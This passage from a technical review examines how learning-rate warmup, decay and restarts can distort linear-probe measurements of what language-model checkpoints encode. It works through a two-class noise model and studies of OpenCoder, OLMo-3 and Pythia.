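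A late fall is harder to produce because s shrinks as the rate decays. Accuracy can then fall only if m shrinks by a larger proportion or another source of spread grows. In this example, m would have to drop from 1.8 to below 0.9. If m instead rose to 1.9, new spread would have to add more than 3.46 to the variance, compared with the 3 that the decay removed. Masking by oscillation therefore can't explain a refitted probe's decline during decay. The decline could still be a schedule artifact, but only if the decay itself pushed the classes together or added another kind of spread.

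### The shape each schedule predicts

If masking is strong enough to affect probe accuracy, the model predicts these shapes for a refitted probe. The frozen-probe column also includes the effect of activations moving away from the old threshold.

| Part of the schedule | Refitted probe | Frozen probe |
|---|---|---|
| Warmup | Rises slowly, or dips if spread outgrows separation | Becomes outdated quickly |
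| Constant rate | Rises with learning, with scatter between neighbouring checkpoints | Declines as the activations drift |
| Cosine decay | Rises more than learning alone would cause | Declines more slowly as the steps shrink |
| WSD decay | Jumps near the end | Rises or falls, depending on whether spread or drift matters more |
| Restart at a high rate | Drops suddenly and recovers in the next decay | Drops and may recover only partly |

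Probe accuracy scatters during a constant-rate phase because each checkpoint has its own random displacement. A peak formed by one or two checkpoints may just reflect a favourable displacement, so several neighbouring checkpoints at each level are needed to establish a rise and fall within that phase.

Cosine schedules cause a different problem. Suppose a network stops learning a property a tenth of the way through its run, so that m stays at 1.5 from then on. A cosine schedule that ends at 10% of the peak would still produce a convincing learning curve:

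| Share of run completed | Cosine | WSD, linear decay to zero over the last 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.775 | 0.773 |
| 50% | 0.820 | 0.773 |
| 90% | 0.900 | 0.829 |
| 100% | 0.906 | 0.933 |

A schedule can also hide a real decline. If m shrank from 1.50 to 0.86 in proportion to the spread, the cosine curve would stay flat at 0.775 despite a 43% loss of separation. Accuracy depends only on the ratio m/s, so many combinations of learning and masking fit the same cosine curve, however many checkpoints a researcher probes. To tell them apart, the researcher needs either a second network with the same amount of training at a different rate or independent knowledge of how s depends on the rate.

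A WSD run avoids this during its stable phase, but a plot of the run can still mislead. If the record stops before the decay, the curve in the first example ends at 0.816 and the property looks only moderately readable, although a short decay would have raised accuracy to about 0.97. Adding one decayed model to the end of a series of trunk checkpoints produces a sudden jump that could be mistaken for late emergence. Placing a branch's endpoint in the middle of the series creates a false peak, because a branch that decays at m = 1.5 scores 0.933 while a later trunk checkpoint with m = 1.8 scores 0.816, even though the separation has grown.

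A checkpoint's step count alone doesn't show how far it is through its learning-rate schedule. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes two kinds of half-billion-parameter checkpoint, both from step 2,000. One was still in warmup, at 9.83% of the peak rate, because the training software based its schedule on 20 million steps. The other had finished a 2,000-step cosine schedule and was at 1% of the peak. The sum of the learning rates up to that step also differs about tenfold between the two. The paper calls the two kinds "not interchangeable" and compares models only within each kind.

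Even two finished models can differ in how their learning rates decayed. In a test run for the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, the length of the decay mattered substantially more than whether the rate ended at zero or at a cosine schedule's usual minimum. In production, the LLM-jp-4 dense model's decay was only half as long in the second phase of training as in the first.

Masking alone predicts a late fall in probe accuracy only when the learning rate restarts. If the fully decayed network in the first example returns to the peak learning rate, its accuracy drops from 0.971 to 0.829 with no loss of separation. The fall should also be quick, just as the hill component returned quickly in the two-weight valley.

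The evidence on restarts doesn't suggest a drop this large. In *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Heuristics*, Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier with a cosine schedule that repeatedly returned the learning rate to its peak. They compared activations just before a restart with activations five epochs later, when the rate was still near its peak, and concluded that the restart had little effect on the representations, especially in early layers. Their measure, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), finds the directions along which two sets of activations correlate best. Like a refitted probe, it ignores invertible linear changes, so high similarity suggests that most refitted probes would also have changed little. But the similarity score is an average over many directions, so it can miss a change in the one that carries a particular property. High similarity also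 doesn't show that a frozen probe would keep its accuracy.

### What happens during warmup

The two-class model is least reliable during warmup because it treats noise as the only effect of the learning rate. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) identifies two phases of training. In the early phase, the loss landscape changes from sharp to flat, and curvature is the main limit on the learning rate. Gradient noise becomes the main influence only in the later phase.

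*Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) works out this limit for a quadratic loss. At a constant rate η, the displacement in a direction with curvature h shrinks only if ηh is below 2. During a linear warmup to the same peak rate, it shrinks on average if ηh at the peak is below about 4.59. Directions with a peak ηh between 2 and 4.59 would therefore settle during warmup and then become unstable at the peak rate, unless their curvature had fallen by then. A dip in probe accuracy near the end of warmup could come from this instability as well as from noise.

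Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training*, measured how strongly early updates change activations. For a batch X and a neuron with weights w, they defined the relative representation change from one update Δw as:

‖ΔwᵀX‖ / ‖wᵀX‖

In a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained without warmup, this ratio was large at the start, even with a modified optimizer that controlled how far each weight vector turned per step. The ratio was large because different examples have similar gradients early in training, so their effects on the activations add up instead of cancelling.

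Runs without warmup progressed faster at first but then fell permanently behind, even though every run ended with the same long decay. In a small image network, the lasting damage correlated with the number of "dead" ReLUs, units whose output is stuck at zero. A dead unit destroys information, so unlike ordinary oscillation, it could permanently lower a refitted probe's accuracy. Two runs with different warmups may therefore give different probe scores even after their learning rates have decayed.

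The effect also depends on the layer. Gotmare and colleagues trained an image classifier with very large batches, raising the learning rate from 0 to 2.5 over the first 200 steps. Without this warmup, the last few layers changed much more over those steps. Freezing these layers for 200 steps gave about the same accuracy as warmup. If language models behave similarly, warmup length should matter most for probes on late layers.

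Li, Agrawal and colleagues found that representations in OLMo-2 and Pythia collapsed towards a few directions as the learning rate ramped up, then spread out over two to three times as many, and later became concentrated again. They measured this with RankMe, an effective number of dimensions that depends on how evenly the variance is distributed. Two directions of equal variance give a RankMe of 2. Shrinking the data tenfold along one of them reduces RankMe to 1.06, but the best linear probe performs exactly as before. So a collapse in RankMe doesn't imply a dip in decodability, though it could hurt probes with a strong weight penalty.

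The ramp may not cause the collapse. Li, Agrawal and colleagues reproduced similar phases in a small linear model with a constant learning rate. All the phases appeared only when some classes were more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than classes, both of which are true of language models.

The Pythia record shows no sign of a warmup dip in the agreement task. Warmup ended at step 1,430, and the refitted probe was already near its ceiling when the learning rate had reached 36% of its peak. With accuracy that high, moderate masking would barely show.

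He and colleagues also trained 31-million-parameter models to test what sets the timing of early learning. They varied the learning rate of the readout alone and tracked directions in its weights that groups of tokens share. Each fourfold increase in the readout's learning rate halved the median step at which these directions peaked in strength, from 128 to 64 to 32. Halving the warmup for the whole network left the median at 64.

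The two results are more compatible than they look. If progress depends on the sum of the learning rates, then during a linear warmup of W steps to a maximum rate P, the progress by step n is about Pn²/(2W). Quadrupling P halves the number of steps needed for the same progress, as He and colleagues observed. Halving W should move the peak only from step 64 to about step 45, which lies between their checkpoints at 32 and 64, so their experiment could have missed a modest effect of warmup length.

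A different experiment shows that warmup can change more than the pace of learning. Müller, Gonon and colleagues (2026), in *Support Before Frequency in Discrete Diffusion*, trained a language model to fill in masked tokens. From its own token scores, they tested when it could pick out plausible words for a gap and when it could rank those words by frequency. They then repeated the training with a 384-step warmup, which lasts about 157 million tokens. The table gives the point at which each ability reached 90% of its peak gain, along with the delay that the sum of learning rates would predict:

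| Ability | No warmup (mean of three runs) | With warmup (one run) | Predicted with warmup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking out plausible words | 116 million tokens | 187 million | 195 million |
| Choosing the most frequent word | 234 million | 192 million | 313 million |
| Ranking pairs of words by frequency | 247 million | 256 million | 326 million |

The prediction works well for the first ability and fails for the other two. One of those two appeared earlier with warmup than in any of the three original runs. The run with warmup used a single random seed, so the exact figures may not replicate, but they are evidence against correcting for warmup by simply rescaling the time axis. The gap between the first two abilities shrank from 118 million tokens to 5 million, so the order in which properties seem to emerge can depend partly on the warmup.

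Some developmental records end during warmup. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, followed a small language model's preference for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences. They found that many wrong preferences formed early and persisted, and that much of the model's grammatical structure took shape around step 6,000. Their settings list a warmup of 32,000 steps, and their last checkpoint is from step 30,800. The learning rate was therefore at about 19% of its peak when the structure formed and 96% when the record ended. The errors persisted through most of the warmup, but the record has no checkpoints at a constant or falling learning rate, so it can't show whether they lasted beyond it.

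## What have probes shown under constant and decaying learning rates?

To test directly how decay affects decodability, one would fit probes at regular intervals through a decay, and fit the same probes to a twin network that kept training on the same data at the constant rate. Three sets of checkpoints offer parts of this test: those from a small language model's cooldown, from a code model with a long constant-rate run and a decaying branch, and from the OLMo-3 models before and after their later stages of pretraining.

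### Next-token probes through a cooldown

Dremov and colleagues fitted new probes to their 210-million-parameter model every 1,000 steps of its cooldown. They probed all 24 layers and the embeddings, which are the vectors that represent the input tokens before the first layer. Each linear probe predicted the next token from the activations at the current one. It trained on a million tokens over 2,000 steps, or about one 512-token passage per step. They scored each probe by its perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better.

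The probes' perplexity fell throughout the cooldown, and relative to its starting level, it fell most in the last layers. Dremov and colleagues suggest that late in training, deeper layers refine their features more than early ones do. But they add that the experiment led them to no useful conclusions about what changes inside the model.

That caution seems right. Most probes in this field recover a labelled property, such as whether a subject is plural. Here the label is the next token, which the network is also trained to predict. The network's perplexity drops sharply during a cooldown, so a probe with the same task should probably improve too. Perplexity is also an average over all tokens, so it can fall while a particular property becomes harder to decode.

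Each probe began as a copy of the network's readout at that checkpoint, which ties its score even more closely to the network's loss. A probe has about 38.6 million weights (768 activations per token times a vocabulary of 50,304), and a million tokens is little data for training so many. A probe on the last layer therefore starts close to the network's own output and probably ends there, so its improvement largely repeats the drop in the loss. In an early layer, the copied readout fits the activations poorly, and the score depends heavily on how much the probe improves in 2,000 steps. This could explain some of the difference between layers. Refitting removes the effect of a linear change in the activations only when the probe reaches its optimum, and these probes may have stopped well short of it.

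The experiment also has no control run that keeps the learning rate constant during the cooldown steps. In the standard set-up, the cooldown runs from step 26,400 to step 33,000, which increases the amount of text the model has trained on by a quarter. A model of this size is still learning quickly after only 2.7 billion tokens, so the probes would probably have improved at the constant rate too, but the experiment didn't measure by how much.

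Dremov and colleagues did run the probes under two cooldown shapes, starting from the same checkpoint. One was the one-minus-square-root decay. The other, which they call "square", keeps the rate high for longer:

η = P × (1 − x²)

As before, P is the peak rate and x is the fraction of the decay already completed. With a cooldown of 6,600 steps, the learning rates at some of the probed checkpoints, as percentages of the peak, are:

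| Steps into the cooldown | One-minus-square-root | Square |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61 | 98 |
| 3,000 | 33 | 79 |
| 5,000 | 13 | 43 |
| 6,000 | 5 | 17 |

At 3,000 steps the two networks have had the same amount of training, but one is at a third of the peak learning rate and the other at nearly four fifths. If probe scores mostly follow the current learning rate, the network at the lower rate should be well ahead then and lose most of its lead by the end. The networks would differ in more than noise, because the learning rates in the square cooldown add up to twice as much, which takes its network further along the river. Dremov and colleagues comment on the difference between layers but not between cooldown shapes. Comparing the two sets of curves step by step would still come closer to isolating the effect of the learning rate than either set does alone.

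### Probes on a long constant-rate run

Two papers by Wilam use the same set of recordings from the code model OpenCoder-1.5B. The set covers 35 checkpoints from the constant-rate trunk, between 4.19 billion and 2.03 trillion training tokens, and 24 from the decaying branch. The first 20 trunk checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. After that, the token count grows by a factor of 1.25 from each checkpoint to the next.

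The probes cover only four networks: an untrained one and the trunk after 1,000, 20,000 and 484,865 steps. Fitting them required the activations for each individual prompt, which Wilam kept only for these four networks, so there are no probe readings from the decaying branch.

Each of 164 linear probes classified whether a token began a particular construct or had another use, based on the activations at that token. Wilam generated the prompts from a few basic code patterns per construct and tested each probe on patterns excluded from its training, so memorizing the training patterns would not be enough to succeed.

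Even so, the task was too easy to show a rise or fall in accuracy. At each trained checkpoint, between 145 and 148 of the 164 probes scored at least 0.99. Wilam also tried a distinction that should have been harder, between "for" in a loop and "for" in a list comprehension. These probes scored between 0.68 and 0.75 on the untrained network, but their median accuracy was 0.999 after 1,000 steps and stayed there. Probing the decaying branch for the same constructs would probably have given the same median, whatever the decay did to the activations.

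The margin could still change. Its median was 3.2 on the untrained network, and it later rose to 16.5 and then fell to 14.8. Both changes were widespread, with the margin growing between the first two trained checkpoints for 128 of the 164 constructs and shrinking by the last checkpoint for 149.

The learning rate did change during the rise. OpenCoder's warmup lasted 2,000 steps, so the first trained checkpoint was halfway through it, at about half the peak rate if the warmup was linear. Some of the increase from 13.8 to 16.5 may therefore be due to warmup. The later fall of about 10% happened entirely at the constant rate, so a similar decline in another network would not by itself be evidence that the schedule caused it.

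This is still a limited counterexample. Accuracy never fell, so the constructs remained about as easy to classify. A change in activation scale could explain part of the drop in margin. The last two measurements are also separated by 96% of the training run, so the margin could have peaked anywhere between them or risen and fallen several times.

### Signal and spread at a constant rate

Wilam's main measurement helps to interpret the margin, although it doesn't use probes. OpenCoder has 147,456 neurons in its feed-forward layers. For each neuron and construct, Wilam took the average activation when the token was in its role and subtracted the average when it was not. The combined size of these differences shows how strongly the network responds to the construct.

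This response shrank over training for 148 of 169 constructs. When Wilam instead expressed each neuron's response in units of its ordinary spread, the neuron's standard deviation on general Python code, it grew for 144 of them. The neurons' ordinary spread had also shrunk, usually by more than the response had. The figures for "for" loops are:

| Tokens seen | Raw response | Response in units of ordinary spread |
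|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion | 184.5 | 239.6 |
| 83.9 billion | 143.0 | 270.9 |
| 2.03 trillion | 96.0 | 251.5 |

The last column rises and falls much like the median margin, although the raw response falls throughout. In the two-class model, the spread s depended only on the learning rate, but in OpenCoder the neurons' spread changed a great deal while the rate stayed constant. Wilam measured this spread over general code rather than within one class, so it differs somewhat from s. Still, the result suggests that a change in spread between two checkpoints is weak evidence of a schedule effect.

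A constant learning rate also doesn't guarantee that updates stay the same size relative to the weights. *Representational drift in a code model* reports that three weight matrices in layer 12 grew by 81% to 89% over pretraining. By the end, a step of the same absolute size was therefore only a little more than half as large relative to those weights. Networks like this one repeatedly normalize their activations, which can cancel part of the effect of larger weights. To the extent that it does, the network behaves as if its learning rate had been slowly falling. The effective step size may therefore have fallen as the margin declined, even without scheduled decay.

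### Neuron turnover on the decaying branch

The evidence on the branch comes from neurons. For each construct, Wilam defined the carriers as the 5% of neurons (7,373) that respond most strongly relative to their ordinary spread. Turnover is the share of carriers that have left the set by a later checkpoint. Two independently drawn sets of prompts gave carrier sets that differed by 16% at the same trained checkpoint, so Wilam subtracted that amount from the turnover.

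All 169 sets kept changing on the trunk, but the change slowed. The median turnover over 20,000 to 30,000 steps was 0.40 above the noise near 84 billion tokens and 0.30 above it at the last point where Wilam could measure it. The learning rate was constant throughout, so the schedule did not cause the slowdown.

Over equal numbers of steps, turnover slowed on the branch for all 169 constructs. But the training data changed at the same time as the learning rate, so Wilam does not attribute the slowdown to either one.

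Some slowing would be expected from the smaller steps alone. Optimizers of the Adam family move each weight by roughly η per step, whatever the size of the gradient. If the steps had independent random directions, D of them would typically move a weight by:

η × √D

If the rate instead fell linearly from η to zero over those D steps, the typical distance would be:

η × √(D/3)

That is 58% as far. Real steps partly cancel, and Wilam found that layer 12's weights moved 0.51 to 0.67 times the random-walk distance over 1,000 steps. But the comparison shows why learning-rate decay should slow turnover even if it doesn't affect how well a probe can read the construct.

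The comparison is harder because the branch comes late in training. Wilam measured how far each construct's whole pattern of responses moved between neighbouring checkpoints, in units of the difference between two sets of prompts. The median was 3.56 just before 84 billion tokens, where checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and 2.91 on the branch, where 24 checkpoints cover about 24,000 steps and the spacing is therefore similar. The trunk has no checkpoints that close together after 84 billion tokens. It might have slowed to 2.91 on its own by the time of the branch.

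Short branches can also create a false impression of stability. Wilam's original rule counted a construct as settled once at least 70% of its carriers survived to a later checkpoint and this remained true to the end. Under that rule, all 169 constructs appeared to settle at the first checkpoint of the branch, because the branch was so short that the sets of carriers had little time to change between any two checkpoints. The corrected rule required a construct to have checkpoints below the threshold before crossing it, and under it, no construct counted as settled. Frozen probes can mislead in the same way, so a probe that works at both ends of a short decay should be compared with one applied across the same number of steps on the trunk.

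### Better predictions on the branch

Wilam also measured the model's loss on tokens that the grammar largely determines, such as the colon after "for x in y". It tracked 24 series of these losses, from 16 constructs. Between 84 billion tokens and the end of the trunk, 20 series were flat, four rose and none fell.

On the branch, five of the 24 series fell. Of the 23 series with a counterpart on the trunk, seven ended below the trunk's floor by more than the noise. The flat losses on the trunk were therefore not the lowest this model could achieve. The river-valley account predicts this pattern, but the new data could also have caused the drop.

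The probes already separated the constructs almost perfectly on the trunk, so the later improvement probably did not come from the constructs becoming decodable. The network may instead have started to use the information better or to assign the right token a higher probability. Probe margins on the branch might help distinguish these possibilities, but probe accuracy could not.

The trunk also shows why frozen and refitted probes can disagree without any decay. At the end of pretraining, Wilam removed each construct's current carriers, which raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than removing random neurons did. Removing the carriers identified at 84 billion tokens instead gave a median extra loss of 0.14 nats, which was not clearly different from zero. Only 14% of the old carriers were still in the current sets. A frozen probe that relied on the old carriers would probably have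 become outdated, even though refitted probes still scored 0.999. The main probes read the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, so neuron turnover doesn't show how quickly those probes would have failed.

### Why the neurons keep changing

Before analyzing the recordings, Wilam predicted that the speed of carrier change would follow the learning rate, so turnover would slow for every construct when the rate began to fall. The prediction came from a mathematical result for two-layer networks, in which gradient noise keeps moving the weights in directions that don't affect the loss. This movement is faster at higher learning rates and slower for inputs that the network sees often.

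The slowdown on the branch fits the first part, but Wilam counts the prediction as untested because the data changed too. The second part failed. Carriers of common constructs did not change more slowly than those of rare ones, with a median rank correlation of −0.07 over the closely spaced checkpoints. *Representational drift in a code model* therefore considers five possible causes:

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
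|---|---|---|
| Gradient noise moves the weights freely | Weight movements look largely random | Turnover slows at a constant rate, and a construct's frequency makes no difference |
| New learning displaces old carriers | Turnover is slightly higher where other carrier sets grow | Neurons that serve many constructs turn over least |
| Carriers broaden to related constructs | None after a correction for shared tokens | Departing neurons do not favour related constructs |
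| Training moves between equivalent solutions | Probes still work, and departed neurons often return | None in these recordings |
| Weight decay moves weights that no longer receive gradients | It can do this in principle | Its share of each step is probably small, and the weights grew |

Wilam finds the fourth explanation best supported. Of the neurons that left a carrier set, 57% later returned, while 17% of matched neurons outside the set at the same time later entered it. The full set never came back. This looks like movement within a large pool of neurons that can all serve as carriers.

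The first and fourth causes are compatible, because gradient noise could cause the movement while the range of equivalent solutions limits it. In that case, a lower learning rate would slow the movement between solutions without necessarily making the construct harder to read. It remains unclear why the movement also becomes more confined at a constant rate. Wilam proposes training one model twice on the same data, once with a constant rate and once with a decaying rate, and saving checkpoints early enough to see the carriers form.

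### Truth probes before and after later training

The OLMo-3 results concern whether a statement is true, which is much harder to decode than Python syntax. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* tests whether a probe can tell true statements from false ones, using pairs such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "Marine Corps". The test statements cover different kinds of fact from the training statements, so a probe might be trained on birthplaces and tested on family names. This makes it harder for the probe to succeed by learning which answers are common.

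The probes were refitted at each checkpoint, with up to a million labelled statements. They read the last token of the prompt, and the error is 1 minus the AUROC, so chance is 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 0. With a million labels, the errors were:

| Checkpoint | OLMo-3 7B | OLMo-3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early in stage 1 | 0.286 (step 10,000) | 0.177 (step 15,000) |
| End of stage 1 | 0.151 | 0.103 |
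| End of stage 2 | 0.105 | not probed |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |

In the 7B model, the error fell by 30% during the second stage, which took 47,684 steps, about 3.4% as many as the first. A power law through the first and last readings of stage 1 would predict a drop of less than half a percent from this much extra training. Even a large difference in batch size between the stages would not account for the difference, so something besides the amount of training must have mattered.

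The learning rate is one possible cause of the drop after stage 1, but *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* does not list the rates at these checkpoints. OLMo 2 32B's learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak and then to zero. If OLMo-3 followed a similar schedule, the later checkpoint in every comparison in the table had both more training and a lower learning rate. Later training stages of such models also commonly use different data, so the drop can't be attributed to the learning rate alone.

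The two-class model can at least test whether reduced oscillation would be enough. With class separation m and spread s:

AUROC = Φ(√2 × m/s)

The fall in error from 0.151 to 0.105 then corresponds to a 21% increase in m/s. Suppose m stayed the same and only s shrank as the learning rate fell from a tenth of its peak to zero. If s² is again 1 plus a term proportional to the learning rate, that term would have to be about 4.8 at the peak rate, compared with 3 in the earlier illustration. This is a lot of oscillation, but the formula alone doesn't rule it out.

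The early checkpoints make this explanation less plausible. If step 10,000 was near the peak rate, s there would have been 2.4 times its final size. To reach an error of 0.286 with that much spread, the 7B model would have needed a separation m about 8% larger than at the end of stage 2. The same calculation for the 32B model, using its released version as the endpoint, gives an early separation about 32% larger than the final one. It's hard to believe that either model distinguished truth from falsehood better at the start of training than at the end. Unless the true schedules were very different, some of the late improvement probably came from new data, or from learning that only became possible at a lower rate.

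The 7B model's error then rose slightly, from 0.105 at the end of stage 2 to 0.111 in the released version, which would appear as a small late decline on a plot of decodability. This rise of 0.006 is barely larger than the difference between repeated results elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* compares two sets of probe results for the same Qwen2.5 base models, with 100,000 labels, and they differ by as much as 0.005. The two 7B scores may also come from different layers, because the procedure chose the best layer separately for each fit. Probing a fixed layer repeatedly, on several checkpoints around the end of stage 2, would show whether the decline is real.

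## How misleading are comparisons between unfinished checkpoints?

One can measure the effect of an unfinished learning-rate schedule by comparing two models trained on the same number of tokens, one at the end of its schedule and the other still far from it. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) did this for task performance rather than decodability. It compared language models trained on 20 and 40 billion tokens with complete schedules to checkpoints taken at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run.

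They tested all four models on multiple-choice questions about common sense and science. Next they fine-tuned each one on 100,000 question-and-answer examples and gave it the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The scores, in percent, were:

| Model | Multiple choice | Level 1, one answer | Level 1, any of 16 | Level 2, one answer | Level 2, any of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
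| 20 billion, full run | 46.43 | 2.75 | 17.85 | 3.36 | 15.10 |
| 20 billion, checkpoint | 46.07 | 2.52 | 11.44 | 1.90 | 12.64 |
| 40 billion, full run | 49.38 | 2.97 | 17.96 | 3.36 | 14.88 |
| 40 billion, checkpoint | 49.06 | 1.37 | 9.38 | 2.68 | 8.72 |

On the multiple-choice questions, the unfinished checkpoints trailed the full runs by only 0.3 to 0.4 points, while doubling the tokens added about 3 points, so comparing unfinished checkpoints would give a fair picture of progress. In mathematics, with 16 attempts per problem, the checkpoints trailed by 2.5 to 8.6 points, far more than the 0.2 points or so by which doubling the tokens changed the full runs' scores.

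The checkpoints also show a decline that the full runs don't. Between 20 and 40 billion tokens, their 16-attempt scores fell from 11.44 to 9.38 on Level 1 and from 12.64 to 8.72 on Level 2. A researcher with only these checkpoints might conclude that the extra pretraining had made the model worse. Over the 1,331 problems in the two levels combined, the fall is more than twice the sampling error. But each score comes from a single model, so chance differences in training or fine-tuning could have contributed. The single-answer scores are too low to add much evidence. On Level 1, the gap at 20 billion tokens is one problem out of 437.

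### What the gap measures

At these two points, the long run was an eighth and a quarter complete. If it followed a cosine schedule ending at 10% of the peak, its learning rate was still about 97% and 87% of the peak. If both runs also had the same peak, the sum of its learning rates up to each point was 1.7 or 1.8 times the total for the matching full run. In the river-valley picture, the checkpoints would therefore have travelled further downstream than the finished models, yet they scored lower.

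Qi and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the checkpoints' lack of learning-rate decay and partly to their lack of data repetition, but their experiment doesn't separate the two. The mathematics scores also depend on how a model responds to fine-tuning, which changes its weights before the test, whereas probing leaves the weights unchanged.

Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning can reverse the advantage of decay. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models with 1 and 8 billion parameters performed better after fine-tuning if they were pre-trained without decay. It tested a range of fine-tuning learning rates, which matters because decayed and undecayed models may need different ones. Decay can still improve the same models' scores before fine-tuning, according to *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*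 (2026).

Instead of decaying the learning rate, that paper's experiment averaged the weights of four checkpoints from a constant-rate run. Averaging cancels some of the noise, and it improved results on tests with long prompts. After fine-tuning on 2.1 billion tokens, the averaged model scored 0.51 points higher than the ordinary checkpoint, but after 4.2 billion it scored 0.16 points lower. A score taken after fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to how much decay would have changed the checkpoint itself.

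### Why no constant can correct for missing decay

If decay always helped by the same amount, researchers could adjust the score of every unfinished checkpoint by that amount. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) comes close to supporting this for models that learn to restore corrupted text. In models with 25 and 85 million parameters, a cooldown over the last 20% of training lowered the loss by 2.45%, with a 99% confidence interval of ±0.138 percentage points. The best learning rate and batch size stayed about the same. The improvement also appeared to hold at 3 and 10 billion parameters, although the undecayed losses for those models were extrapolated, not measured.

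Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, tested the claim on ordinary language models with 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They varied the peak learning rate and batch size, and for each run decayed the learning rate over the last 20% of several token budgets. They compared the loss after each decay with the constant-rate run's loss at the same number of tokens. The improvement was generally larger with a higher learning rate or a smaller batch, both of which make updates noisier. It was also larger in bigger models and tended to grow as training went on.

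These differences changed which run was best. Without decay, the lowest learning rate tried, 0.00025, consistently gave the lowest loss. With decay, the best rate was up to four times as high, so ranking the undecayed runs would have led to the wrong choice of learning rate.

The two studies are partly compatible. The diffusion study tuned the learning rate for each batch size, so its 2.45% may describe well-tuned runs, while Ajroldi and colleagues compared good and bad settings. But their results conflict on whether decay changes the best learning rate. Differences in training objective and optimizer could explain the conflict, but neither study tested this.

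*Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* may explain the effect of model size. In its theory, greater model capacity speeds up learning but makes old noise fade more slowly. A larger model would then carry more old noise at a given point in the stable phase and gain more from a decay.

Formulas for the loss can allow for such differences by tracking how much decay has taken place. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024) uses:

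L = L₀ + A × S₁^(−α) − C × S₂

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates so far, S₂ grows as the learning rate falls, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the loss curves. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) uses a version in which each cut in the learning rate takes effect gradually. With its fitted setting, half the benefit of a sudden cut arrives within about 173 steps and 90% within about 575.

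The same paper found that the correction depends on what one measures. Its models learned from both text and captioned images, and the benefit of decay grew with model size for the loss on text but not for the loss on captions. If two losses in one model need different corrections, we can't apply a correction estimated from the loss to a probe.

Even if every checkpoint had the same noise, adding the same correction to each probe accuracy would distort the curve, because the effect of decay also depends on class separation. In the two-class model, suppose decay halves the spread s from 2 to 1. Accuracy then rises from 0.60 to 0.69 when the class separation m is 0.5, from 0.77 to 0.93 when m is 1.5, and from 0.93 to nearly 1 when m is 3.

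### Learning rate relative to the size of the weights

Two checkpoints can also have the same learning rate but different amounts of noise if the weights have grown between them, as some of OpenCoder's did. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, define the effective learning rate of a weight matrix W as:

η_eff = η / ‖W‖

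Here ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If ‖W‖ doubles while η stays constant, the effective rate halves.

Liu and colleagues tested whether this ratio determines the loss. They trained a model under WSD, then trained copies whose learning rates rose steadily, fell steadily or oscillated. After every step, they rescaled each copy's weights to keep its effective rate equal to the original's. Across 26 such comparisons, the median difference in loss was 0.0025, and none exceeded 0.005. Changing only the random seed in one of these models changed the loss by 0.011 to 0.016. A network with a rising learning rate can therefore have almost the same loss curve as one with a decaying rate, if its weights grow fast enough.

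The match depends on the architecture. In one model, the average difference rose from 0.0023 to 0.0052 when Liu and colleagues removed a normalization step inside the attention layers, and to 0.0184 when they also fixed the adjustable scales in the remaining normalization layers. They also caution that two networks with matching losses may have different representations. Equal effective rates therefore don't guarantee equal probe scores.

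The ratio helps explain why models trained with weight decay often have a higher loss at first, but a lower one at the end, than models trained without it. Weight decay, a common setting separate from learning-rate decay, multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is often 0.1. Without it, the weights grow and make the effective rate fall faster than the scheduled rate, so using weight decay keeps the effective rate higher for longer.

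Liu and colleagues replaced η with the effective rate in the functional scaling law described earlier, which splits the loss into a learning part and a noise part. In this version, a higher effective rate speeds up learning but also adds noise, which can hide the gain until the rate comes down. They fitted the formula to four runs and used it to predict two others in which the size of the weights was fixed. The average prediction error was 0.021 with effective rates and 0.251 with ordinary ones.

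### How a longer decay changes the winner

This account can be tested. If noise is hiding the benefit of weight decay, a short learning-rate decay might end before the benefit shows, while a longer one should reveal it. Liu and colleagues trained a 135-million-parameter model with and without weight decay, keeping the peak learning rate and the total amount of training the same. The model with weight decay still had the higher loss at the end when the learning rate came down over the last 10% of the run, but it finished with the lower loss when the learning rate came down over the last 30%.

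Liu and colleagues end both schedules at a tenth of the peak learning rate. Which run did better depended on the length of the decay, even though the final learning rate and the number of training steps stayed the same. This would be expected if noise from earlier in training takes time to fade. They show only one pair of runs for each length of decay, so it is unclear how reliably the crossover occurs with other seeds.

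The two-weight valley shows how a faster learner can look worse. Take two runs of 1,000 steps, with the same slope and noise as before:

| Learning rate | River component | Hill component | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.0100 | 0.0263 | 0.0163 |
| 0.05 | −0.0050 | 0.0128 | 0.0078 |

The slower run has the lower loss, although it has made half as much progress. If we cut both learning rates by the same proportion and let the weights settle, ignoring any further movement along the river, the faster run has the lower loss once the rates are below about 39% of their original values. If the decay stops at half the original rates, the slower run still appears better.

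### When the order survives

Decay usually doesn't change the ranking of runs that differ in less important ways. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* compared the losses of 100-million-parameter models with different warmup lengths, before and after a 5,000-step decay to zero. Of 223 pairs of runs, 202 kept their order, and the best warmup length stayed the same in 22 of 30 groups. In the other eight, the best warmup was longer after the decay. Choosing the run with the lowest loss before the decay raised the final loss by less than 0.01 in every group.

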